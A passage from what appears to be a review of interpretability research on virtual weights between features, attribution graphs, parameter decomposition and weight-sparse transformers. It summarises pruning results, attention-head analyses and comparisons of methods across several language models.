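To see whether these patterns hold more widely, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Ranking by size instead gave a smaller gap, and in some families no gap.

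They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Even the last increase is only 1.4% of the 4.94 nats the weights contribute. Removing the smallest weights first did worse at every level, and within every family except the negative Features→Logits weights. But 50 million weights is still about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1% of the virtual weights, which roughly matches the original parameter count, the predictions became much worse.

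A better ranking probably wouldn't change this result much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% were dead. Many of the positive values were tiny, but tens of percent of the weights were helpful even after excluding those that could be zero within the margin of error. On this evidence, a rule that never removes a helpful weight would leave tens of millions of connections to interpret in a one-layer model.

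The result looks better if we count how much the weights help. The top 2.43% of the sample accounts for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the top 13.6% accounts for 99%. In the full model, 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original parameter count. That many might be acceptable if most were easy to understand. Finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of compute even for this model.

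In the sample, the combined harm from harmful weights was about a thirteenth of the combined help from helpful ones. Scaled up to the whole model, the harm comes to roughly half a nat, assuming that the effects of separate removals add up.

### Effects of removing weights together

The assumption that effects add up is doubtful. Suppose an interference weight adds 3 to the logit of a token that is never correct, another weight subtracts 3 from the same logit in the same contexts, and the token's probability is 0.001 with both in place. By the exact formula:

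| Removed | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| The interference weight | −0.001 |
| The weight that cancels it | +0.019 |
| Both | 0 |

The second weight counts as helpful, but it only undoes the first, so the model would lose nothing if both were removed. Some of the 47.6% may be weights of this kind, since other paths do lower the logit of "utions" after "IN". When two weights do the same job, like the two negative weights in the pentagon, removing only one at a time underestimates their importance.

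The pruning results suggest that scores for single weights underestimate the effect of removing many weights together. From the cutoffs that Turner and colleagues report, we calculate that the least effective 85% of weights have a combined effectiveness of at most 0.052 nats, but removing them together raised the loss by 0.070. The comparison is rough because effectiveness estimates a change in the predictions, not in the loss.

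Turner and colleagues suspect that no scoring scheme would give a much sparser version of their one-layer model. But their evidence comes mainly from removing weights one at a time, so a method that chooses weights jointly, like the one Arora and colleagues tried on the toy model, might do better.

### Dependence on the chosen units

The percentages also depend on the units, because the same computation can involve many connections in one set of units and few in another. For example, if the model treats all tokens that end a word alike, a single connection between word endings and word beginnings could replace thousands of connections between individual tokens. Turner and colleagues think better units are the most promising way forward. They note that several of their transcoder's features still respond to unrelated things, and that the four heads probably do too.

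Using a transcoder is now more open to question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, concluded that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. With its 1,024 neurons as units, the one-layer model would expand to about 240 million virtual weights and wouldn't need an error term. The Tokens→Logits, Tokens→OV→Logits and QK families, which make up most of the total, would stay the same. So even if neurons proved to be the better units, "IN"→"utions" would still be an interference weight.

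The choice of model also limits the results, because most language models have many layers and use normalization, which multiplies every virtual weight by a factor that depends on the text. Turner and colleagues say their two scores may be useful for weights into logits in other models, but that the scores don't scale well to the largest models for the other families of weights.

### Removing a virtual weight isn't an edit to the model

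We can set a virtual weight to zero in the expanded model, but generally not in the transformer itself. Turner and colleagues point out that this distinguishes their work from ordinary pruning, which deletes parameters. The matrix W_U W_EP has a rank of at most 256. Setting one entry of such a matrix to zero usually raises its rank to 257, which no choice of embedding and unembedding for a 256-dimensional stream can produce. We could reduce the weight from "IN" to "utions" by changing the row of W_U for "utions", but all 29,696 virtual weights that feed that logit depend on the same row. Helpfulness therefore measures what a weight contributes to the computation, but it doesn't give us a way to repair the model.

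Real parameters can be deleted individually, but we seldom know what they do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single parameters from the MLP layers of four models and recorded where the predictions changed. For each parameter, a language model wrote short rules describing those places. To test a rule, the researchers removed the parameter everywhere except where the rule applied, and then only where it applied. They counted the parameter as interpretable if the rule covered at least three quarters of the parameter's effect and applied to no more than half of the text. The table gives the share of nonzero parameters that reliably passed on ten new samples of text.

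| Model | Interpretable parameters |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The sparse models are trained with most of their weights forced to zero, a method that *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) introduced to make circuits easier to interpret. These models don't need to be expanded into virtual weights, because the few remaining parameters already form small circuits. However, the method requires training a new model, and sparser models are less capable. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori, who found that these small, readable circuits can misrepresent what the model computes.

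## Fixed weights combined with activation data in larger models

The one-layer model has 331 million virtual weights, few enough for researchers to score the effectiveness of each. The largest transcoder that researchers at Anthropic trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024, has 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs. That is too many connections to remove one at a time, so researchers combine virtual weights with data on which features are active, or look for units with fewer important connections between them.

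### The two factors of an attribution

An attribution is the amount that one feature contributes to another feature's input on a particular text. Suppose feature j of an early transcoder has activation z_j(t) at position t and writes along the direction d_j, and feature i of a later transcoder reads along e_i. The contribution through the residual stream is

z_j(t) · (e_iᵀ d_j)

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) calls the first factor input-dependent and the second, which is the virtual weight from j to i, input-invariant. A new text changes only the first factor.

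A feature can also influence a later one at another position, through an attention head. If the head at position t gives position s the attention A_ts, the contribution is

A_ts z_j(s) · (e_iᵀ W_OV d_j)

Two of these numbers depend on the text, but the factor in brackets is fixed. For example, let d_j = (1, 0) and e_i = (1, 3), and let the OV matrix be W from the three-token example, which sends d_j to (0, 2). The direct virtual weight is 1 and the one through the head is 6. If the source has activation 0.5 and the head's attention weight on it is 0.25, the source contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 at its own position and 0.25 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.75 at the other.

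Two features many layers apart have a separate product of this kind for every chain of heads between them. Current methods add up all the chains by replacing e_iᵀ d_j with e_iᵀ J d_j, where J is the Jacobian of the layers in between, computed with attention patterns, normalization and activation functions held constant. J depends on the text, so the total no longer splits into an activation and a fixed weight. Individual paths still split this way, but only if we ignore normalization or record its scale.

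### Virtual weights between millions of features

In March 2025, the Anthropic team that proposed ERA and TWERA tried to read the virtual weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku and of an 18-layer research model. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The virtual weight from feature s to feature t therefore adds up everything that s writes before t reads:

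V_st = e_tᵀ Σ d_s^ℓ

where ℓ runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. If a feature writes (1, 0) in layer 3 and (0, 2) in layer 4, its virtual weight to a layer-5 feature that reads along (1, 1) is 3. To a layer-4 feature with the same reading direction, it is 1.

The researchers' first example was a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. When the researchers ranked the connections by TWERA instead, many more made sense. The new list still included the best entries from the old one, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee, but left out many unrelated concepts.

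To see how common such odd connections are, the researchers sampled 1,000 features that appear in the model's circuits for addition. They counted a weight as unused if the two ends of its connection were never active together on about 150 million tokens. Often fewer than 10% of the smallest weights were used. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion were unused.

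*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes this finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original measurements come from the 18-layer model. The team that made them said the result suggests interference but does not prove it. A larger sample of text might contain the missing cases, and a strong negative weight may be the reason its target is never active alongside its source. The team also did not remove the unused weights to see whether the loss changed, as researchers later did in the one-layer model.

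### Addition, where the weights are readable

Virtual weights were much easier to interpret when the team restricted them to the narrow task of addition. They ran 10,000 prompts, one for each ordered pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of them. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model. Most of the virtual weights between the remaining features were interpretable.

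The connections form three stages. In the sum 36 + 59, some features respond to a number ending in 6 and others to one ending in 9. These feed a "lookup table" feature that responds to the combination of 6 and 9, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. A parallel path estimates the rough size of the answer, and the two paths together give 95.

The lookup stage is necessary for the same reason that separate contributions from each letter can't solve the task with the strings ACQT and BDQT. A single feature that sums contributions from the two numbers and responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4.

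The researchers also reversed Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for a number ending in 6. This switched off the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5, but barely affected the estimate of size. The model then confidently answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. This supports the separation into two paths, although the researchers warned against reading too much into the specific wrong answer.

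Outside such narrow domains, they found the global connections in both models mostly hard to understand. One exception was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But reweighting by TWERA introduces its own problems, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that it makes the result depend on the dataset. The direct virtual weights also leave out everything that passes through attention.

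The team therefore relied mainly on attribution graphs for single prompts. On average, 235 of the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder are active on a token. These form about 27,000 pairs, while the full set forms 450 trillion. Virtual weights from inactive features contribute nothing, so the graphs can omit them. The graphs can also include attention, because the prompt fixes the attention patterns.

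These graphs predicted the effects of interventions fairly well. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But each graph covers only one prompt, and the researchers said they still aimed to find a set of interpretable units whose connections hold across all prompts.

### Attention heads in terms of features

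In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had no way to extract features from superposition, so they described heads by the eigenvalues of matrix products. In Anthropic's July 2025 research updates, Olah restated their account in terms of features. For a feature X, he writes prev(X) for the feature "X was present at the previous token" and say(X) for the feature that makes the model produce X.

| Head | Matrix | Expected connections |
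|---|---|---|
| Copying head | OV | X to say(X) |
| Previous-token head | OV | X to prev(X) |
| Induction head | OV | X to say(X) |
| Induction head | QK | X at the query with prev(X) at the key |

Olah expects the induction head's QK matrix to have a second set of connections. If the token before the query is Y, the head should attend to a key that has Y two tokens before it.

The eigenvalue test worked in small models because token embeddings are roughly the simplest input features, and the rows of the unembedding are roughly the corresponding say(X) features. The product W_U W_OV W_E therefore picks out the part of the OV matrix that connects X to say(X). In a copying head this part is nearly diagonal with positive entries, so its eigenvalues are positive.

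It also shows why the eigenvalues of W_OV alone can miss copying. For example, two tokens in a four-dimensional stream could have embeddings along the first two axes and unembedding rows along the last two. If W_OV sends the first axis to the third, the second to the fourth, and the other two to zero, attending to either token raises only that token's logit, by 1, and W_U W_OV W_E is the identity. But applying W_OV twice gives zero, so all its eigenvalues are zero. Copying shows up in them only if the directions for X and say(X) overlap.

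### Explaining where a head attends

An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns doesn't show why the model attended where it did, which can be the most interesting step. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads that someone loved visiting Aunt Sally, followed by a new sentence that breaks off after "Aunt", and predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally".

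Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by writing the stream vectors at the query and the key as sums of features. If the query has features with activations a_i and directions v_i, and the key has features with activations b_j and directions w_j, the score expands into terms

a_i b_j · (v_iᵀ W_QK w_j)

along with terms for biases and for the part of the stream that the features don't reconstruct. These are QK attributions. The factor in brackets is again a fixed weight, but it now multiplies two activations instead of one.

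In a variant of the prompt, the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Mary". Here the researchers found two separate matches between the query and the key "Sue". With invented activations and weights, the main terms might look like this:

| Query feature | Key feature "follows Mary" | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 6 | 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | 2 |

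The score is the total, 8. Each match adds to it separately, and the cross terms are weak. The table has rank two, so no single pair of query and key directions could produce it. The real heads had even more terms.

QK attributions also need a way to find the heads that matter. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the stream at every layer and connecting only features in adjacent layers. Head h then contributes

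A_ts^h a_s a_t · (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s)

to the edge from feature s to feature t, an amount they call its head loading. The price is that connections through the MLP layers are no longer linear, as they are with transcoders, and may be specific to the prompt.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of the total. When they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" only where it entered the QK computation of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they also froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that other heads otherwise compensate.

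A second case connects the prompt-specific results to fixed weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads' queries flipped the answer. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads also appear to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

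The eigenvalues of W_QK skew positive for the first group of heads and negative for the second, which fits the heads' behaviour. They can be calculated without a prompt or a set of features, but Kamath and colleagues noticed the pattern only after using attributions to find these heads.

QK attributions explain attention scores but not attention patterns, which also depend on the scores of competing positions. The method provides the terms for every position, including negative terms, but researchers still have to search them for the important inhibition.

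### Describing features from weights alone

Golimblevskaia and colleagues ask how many features we can describe without collecting examples of text that activate them. Their method, WeightLens, works through a model from its first layer to its last. For each transcoder feature, it takes three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's reading direction by the token embeddings, and its writing direction by the unembedding. Keep the tokens whose weights are extreme outliers, at least 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2 small and 4.5 in two larger models.
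2. Calculate the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers. Take over the token descriptions of those more than 3 standard deviations from the mean.
3. Run the model on each candidate input token by itself, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

The method isn't purely weight-based because its last step uses activations, and training the transcoders requires text. But generating the descriptions doesn't require a dataset or a language model.

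One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the check is necessary. It responds to the word "all", but the tokens with the largest direct weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. On a prompt that ends in "all", the embedding of "all" contributes 8.91 to the feature's input, and another "all" feature in layer 18 contributes 8.03. WeightLens finds the connection to the layer-18 feature because the virtual weight between the two features is extremely large. The layer-18 feature is easier to interpret, since its top tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL", and the embedding contributes 60.67 to its input on the same prompt.

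The share of features that ended up with a validated description varied between the models:

| Model | Features with a validated description |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% |

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared these descriptions with two sets that language models wrote from strongly activating text. They used about 250 features per layer, with a language model as the judge. WeightLens did as well or better overall. Its descriptions were generally clearer and better at predicting inputs that activate the feature. The activation-based descriptions scored higher on purity, which measures whether the feature is active only on what the description covers. WeightLens tends to miss the other contexts in which a feature is active. All the methods scored poorly at predicting how a feature changes the model's output.

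The method is limited to features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. Its third step removes all surrounding text, so a feature that needs a combination of tokens fails the test even if the virtual weights are correct. For example, a layer-3 feature in Gemma responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. A feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but neither word activates it alone. WeightLens therefore rejects a connection that may well be real. It accepts "receptor", an unrelated word that activates the same matplotlib feature.

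Such features are most common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where the share of validated descriptions drops. GPT-2 has no such drop, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the rotary position embeddings in Gemma and Llama. The features that WeightLens can't describe are also hard for activation-based methods, whose descriptions of them score poorly.

CircuitLens, a companion method, describes these features using text examples. It samples 100 examples from the whole range of a feature's activation and uses attributions through attention heads to find the earlier tokens that contributed to the activation. It then hides the rest of the text and groups the examples by the features and heads that caused the activation. A language model describes each group and combines the descriptions.

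In Gemma, features in layer 0 averaged 1.05 groups each, while those in layer 7 averaged 4.5, so the same activation in the middle of the model often has several causes. With 24 million tokens of text, CircuitLens was competitive with a method that used 2.3 billion. CircuitLens still did best with the larger dataset, and adding the tokens from WeightLens made it less sensitive to the choice of data.

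### Splitting the weight matrices themselves

Transcoders replace part of the model with a substitute, which may reproduce the right output by a different mechanism. Parameter decomposition avoids the substitute by dividing the model's own weights into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices and a small remainder Δ:

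W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each part c reads along the direction v_c and writes along the direction u_c. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition. If part b belongs to an earlier matrix, the product v_cᵀ u_b is again a virtual weight, here from part b to part c.

Many sums give the same W, so the VPD method needs a criterion for choosing one. It trains a second network to estimate how important each part is for each token, and penalizes that network for rating many parts as important. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant parts is removed. To enforce this, VPD searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most, and trains to reduce that change.

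The last condition matters for parts that cancel each other, as some weights in the one-layer model may. Removing such parts together would leave the output unchanged, so a test that always did this would count both as unimportant. VPD also removes them separately, which changes the output, so it must either count both as important or merge them.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that VPD gives a better trade-off than transcoders between the number of active parts and accuracy, with similar interpretability and less splitting of one feature into many narrow ones. VPD also found parts that span several attention heads, which an expansion by individual heads would divide. To test their understanding, the researchers edited the parts involved in predicting emoticons, which changed the model's behaviour in a predictable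 way. Virtual weights between transcoder features generally don't allow such edits.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extends parameter decomposition to larger models. Its method, ASPD, ties each part of a matrix to a feature in the residual stream and switches that part on only when the feature is active. It also trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

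To find connected parts, Cao and colleagues multiply how much they are used together by how well their directions align:

E[g_c · m_b] (u_b · v_c)

Here m_b is the amount that the earlier part b contributes on a token, and g_c is 1 when the later part c is on and 0 otherwise. The second factor is the virtual weight. The score has the same form as ERA, with parts of matrices in place of features, so it depends on the data in the same way. Unlike a transcoder feature's activation, m_b can be negative. If b contributes 1 on half the tokens where c is on and −1 on the other half, the score is zero even though b affects c on all of them.

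Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one weight matrix in each of three models. In the first test, a language model had to pick out the one text in five that came from a different part, so random guessing would score 0.20. In the second, the researchers deleted the parts most strongly linked to a target feature and measured how much of the effect was confined to that feature, compared with deleting random parts.

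| Method | Test | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | Picking out the odd text | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder variant | Picking out the odd text | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | Picking out the odd text | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| ASPD | Precision of deletion (random = 1) | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder variant | Precision of deletion (random = 1) | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
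| VPD | Precision of deletion (random = 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD does no better than chance in Gemma and barely better than chance in Qwen. But three matrices are a small sample, and VPD's training targets the whole model's final output, which is a harder signal to use when studying only one matrix deep inside a large model. The transcoder variant beats ASPD on some measures, so basing the parts on activations seems to matter more than the specific design.

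They also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and looked for the circuit that identifies indirect objects. Parts of the duplicate-token and induction heads had some of the strongest connections to an inhibition head, as expected from earlier work. Deleting one pair of parts from that head's query and key matrices largely suppressed its characteristic attention. The researchers already knew which heads to examine, so the result confirms that the parts match a known circuit but doesn't test whether the method could find a new one.

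### Training models with few connections

A third way to deal with the large number of virtual weights is to train a model with few nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so the coordinates become meaningful units, unlike in an ordinary transformer.

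The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices in Python code, such as whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units that could do it while all other units were fixed at their average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one with the same overall loss.

They then examined three circuits by hand and counted all the nonzero weights that connect the main units to the rest of the network. This count measures how hard it would be to find the circuit from the weights alone.

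| Task | Main units | Connections to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a quotation mark | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 channels | 283 |
| Remembering a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of its 41 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron as a key and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Because there are so few other connections to rule out, the researchers are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without data from the task. They doubt that this is possible for the other two circuits. Their description of the bracket circuit leaves out its smaller components, which have another 1,217 connections.

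The bracket circuit did allow a stronger test. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. When the researchers made the lists longer, the complete model failed as they had predicted. Dense models of similar ability also failed on longer lists. This is good evidence for the researchers' reading of the weights, since the prediction concerned inputs outside the original task.

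A summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes the circuits as global and independent of any one datapoint, unlike attribution graphs. The connections are the same for every text, but the researchers used task data to select them, and only some of the units they checked kept exactly the same meaning across all the training text.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the method has not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing interpretability. The researchers don't expect it to produce competitive models. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with linear maps, called bridges, to translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense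 model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They consider these results preliminary.

### What a single weight can be said to do

If a sparse model's connections are global, each should have a description that holds on all texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this and found that most weights failed, though the pass rate depended heavily on how they scored the descriptions. On the text used to write the descriptions, 37.3% of the nonzero weights passed in OpenAI's sparse code model and 12.0% in Pythia-70m, a dense model. On a single new sample, the rates fell to 35.3% and 5.0%, and almost none of Pythia's weights passed reliably on ten new samples. Most of the dense model's apparent successes were therefore accidents of the original text, and other methods that explain a weight from the examples on which it was found may have the same problem.

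Descriptions of individual weights can reveal details that a label for the whole neuron would hide. For example, the activations of one neuron in the sparse code model suggest that it detects numbers. Each of its nine nonzero input weights has its own description, and different weights respond to numbers with one, two or three digits.

The language model's rules were short checks on a token and its immediate neighbours. They couldn't test for meaning, or for conditions such as being inside an open string, so some weights may have failed only because the rules were too simple. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but didn't change the order of the models. We can use a successful rule to tell when a weight matters, but not to work out what it computes.

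### Neurons as units for larger models

In the March 2025 comparison, the Anthropic team found that transcoder features were substantially better than neurons on their measures of sparsity, accuracy and interpretability. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which makes neurons a more serious alternative. Neurons require no extra training, and there are far fewer of them than the 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This matters because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of units.

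However, this finding does not establish everything we need to interpret a virtual weight. A neuron could contribute one concept in French text and an unrelated one in computer code without contributing both at once. Its virtual weight to another neuron would be the same in both settings, so we would need activation data to tell which concept the connection serves.
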